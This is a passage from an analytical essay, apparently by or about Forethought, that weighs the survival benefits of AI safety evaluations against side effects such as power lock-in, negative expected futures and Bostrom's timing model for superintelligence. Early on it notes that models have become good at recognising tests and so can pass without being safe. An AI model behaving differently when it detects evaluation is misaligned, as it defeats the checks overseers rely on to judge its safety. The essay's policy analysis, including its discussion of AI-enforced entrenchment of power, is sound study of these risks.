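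Taken at face value, the estimate implies a survival effect much larger than 0.001. If there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that evaluations could prevent, a 39% success rate would raise S by up to 0.0078. At 0.0078, the break-even loss in F would be almost 1%, so even the larger trajectory estimate of 0.5% would not outweigh the gain.

Later events support some of the guesses better than others. Leading companies adopted tests quickly, so non-adoption is mostly no longer a worry for them. But models have become good at recognising tests, which makes it easier to pass without being safe, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra despite the British institute's findings. Suppose that adoption is now certain, the chance of passing without fixing the problem is 40%, and the chance that companies ignore an alarming result is 50%. If the other guesses stay the same, the overall chance of success falls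 to about 20%. S would still rise by up to 0.004 if the preventable risk is 2%.

The estimate of a 2% chance that evaluations speed up AI development looks too low to account for the wider effects of testing. It covered only technical insights, such as a developer learning from a test how to build a stronger model. It left out the possibility that publicity attracts investors or that rivals hurry after seeing each other's scores. None of the six failures concerned what the future would be like if humanity survived.

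### Whether side effects last

Effects on the long-run trajectory matter much less if later events undo them. Almost every advantage that a company or government has gained has eventually disappeared, whereas extinction would be permanent. If the side effects of testing fade in the same way, even a very small increase in the chance of survival could outweigh them.

To answer this objection, Forethought looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future, and that make the future predictably better or worse. Most side effects of testing don't last long enough. For example, Project Glasswing gave large security firms a head start, but from October 2026 smaller firms could apply for Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. The next president can also revoke the federal order.

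Laws may last longer than people expect. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, since chance largely decides very close votes. Passing raised the probability that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Policies that directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage persisted less. Testing laws get plenty of coverage but directly affect only a few companies, so his results don't clearly show whether they would be more or less persistent than other policies.

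A century is short compared with the whole future, so a testing law that lasts only 100 years has a trajectory effect only if it changes something more durable. Forethought thinks such durable changes are fairly likely to become possible within the lifetimes of people alive today, because advanced AI could remove the main reasons power has always changed hands: rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and outsiders overthrow them. A government might last indefinitely if it trained an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and stored copies of the original to check that later versions had not changed.

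The government would not need this technology at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure their power for another twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure it for forty. A rule that lasts only a decade could therefore have a permanent effect if it helped determine who held power during that decade.

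Among the seven cases, federal review has the most plausible route to such an effect. Suppose the NSA keeps its role for ten years, officials use early access to favour a few companies, and one of those companies or the government then gets a decisive lead in AI. Testing rules would have helped determine who controlled the most powerful technology in the world. Any of these steps could easily not happen, and the lead might have gone to the same people without any review. The state laws have a weaker connection to control of AI. They mostly require large developers to publish what they are doing, which could make it slightly harder to concentrate power in secret.

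Forethought expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through something other than human extinction or AI takeover. This figure is a judgement and covers all causes. Testing rules could account for only a small part of it, which is one reason to put the chance in the earlier estimate closer to 1% than 5%. But after the corrections for small disasters and rival models, the survival gain may not outweigh even a 1% chance.

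Legislators can reduce the danger of lock-in without giving up tests. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly proposed that every law end after 19 years. More recently, the members of Intelsat, the international satellite project, began under interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. A testing law with an expiry date would probably keep most of its survival benefit, since legislators could renew it if it worked. It would also make it harder for an agency or a few companies to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one.

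### If the expected future is bad

Forethought assumes that F is positive, which means that survival is good for the long-run future. F is an average, so it can be positive even if some possible futures are worse than nothing. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 0.25 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.25 give an average of 0.2.

If the bad futures were likely or terrible enough to make the average negative, a higher chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future. With F at −0.2, raising S by 0.001 would lower it by 0.0002, and evaluations would need to raise F by at least 0.00025, from −0.2 to −0.19975, to make up for the loss. Better institutions would then be the only long-run argument for testing, and the rule that compares proportional changes would no longer work.

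A person can hold this view and still want to prevent catastrophes. Forethought says its argument concerns only the long-term future and leaves out obvious moral reasons to prevent a disaster, such as not wanting oneself and one's loved ones to die. But if F is negative, it matters much more whether evaluations lead to a world in which a few people hold unchecked power, since those people might cause much of the suffering that makes the future bad.

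### If only people alive now count

Some moral views give no weight to people who don't yet exist and may never exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores one such view in a working paper on when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could stop ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, people's life expectancy rises as long as

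*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

On this view, delay does serious harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.002% of the world's population, and each of them might have lived for centuries if superintelligence had arrived in time. If S is 0.8, raising it by 0.001 increases everyone's chance of reaching that future by 0.125%. That gain would justify a delay of up to about 60 days, after which the additional deaths would outweigh it. Testing held up GPT-6 Astra by four weeks at most, and a late product launch need not delay superintelligence at all, so the known delays were easily justified if they raised S by 0.001. They would not be justified if the gain were a hundred times smaller and superintelligence arrived four weeks later as a result.

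In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety research is making steady progress, though the best delay is usually less than ten years. For many of the inputs he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Good evaluations would help during that pause because they could show whether the risk was still falling. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

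Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the paper's moral view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

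Counting only existing people improves the case for biological safeguards in one respect, because it gives more weight to preventing ordinary epidemics, which count for little when compared with the whole future. Safeguards that prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year from these epidemics would save 100,000 lives over a decade. If they also raise S by 0.0000085 in that decade, they would save about 70,000 existing people from extinction in expectation. Preventing ordinary epidemics would then be the larger part of the benefit.

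Trajectory effects would also still matter on this view. A regime that lasted for thousands of years would mostly harm people who don't yet exist, whom this view ignores. But if Bostrom is right about medicine, many people alive today could expect to live for more than a thousand years under whatever arrangements companies and governments make in the next few decades.
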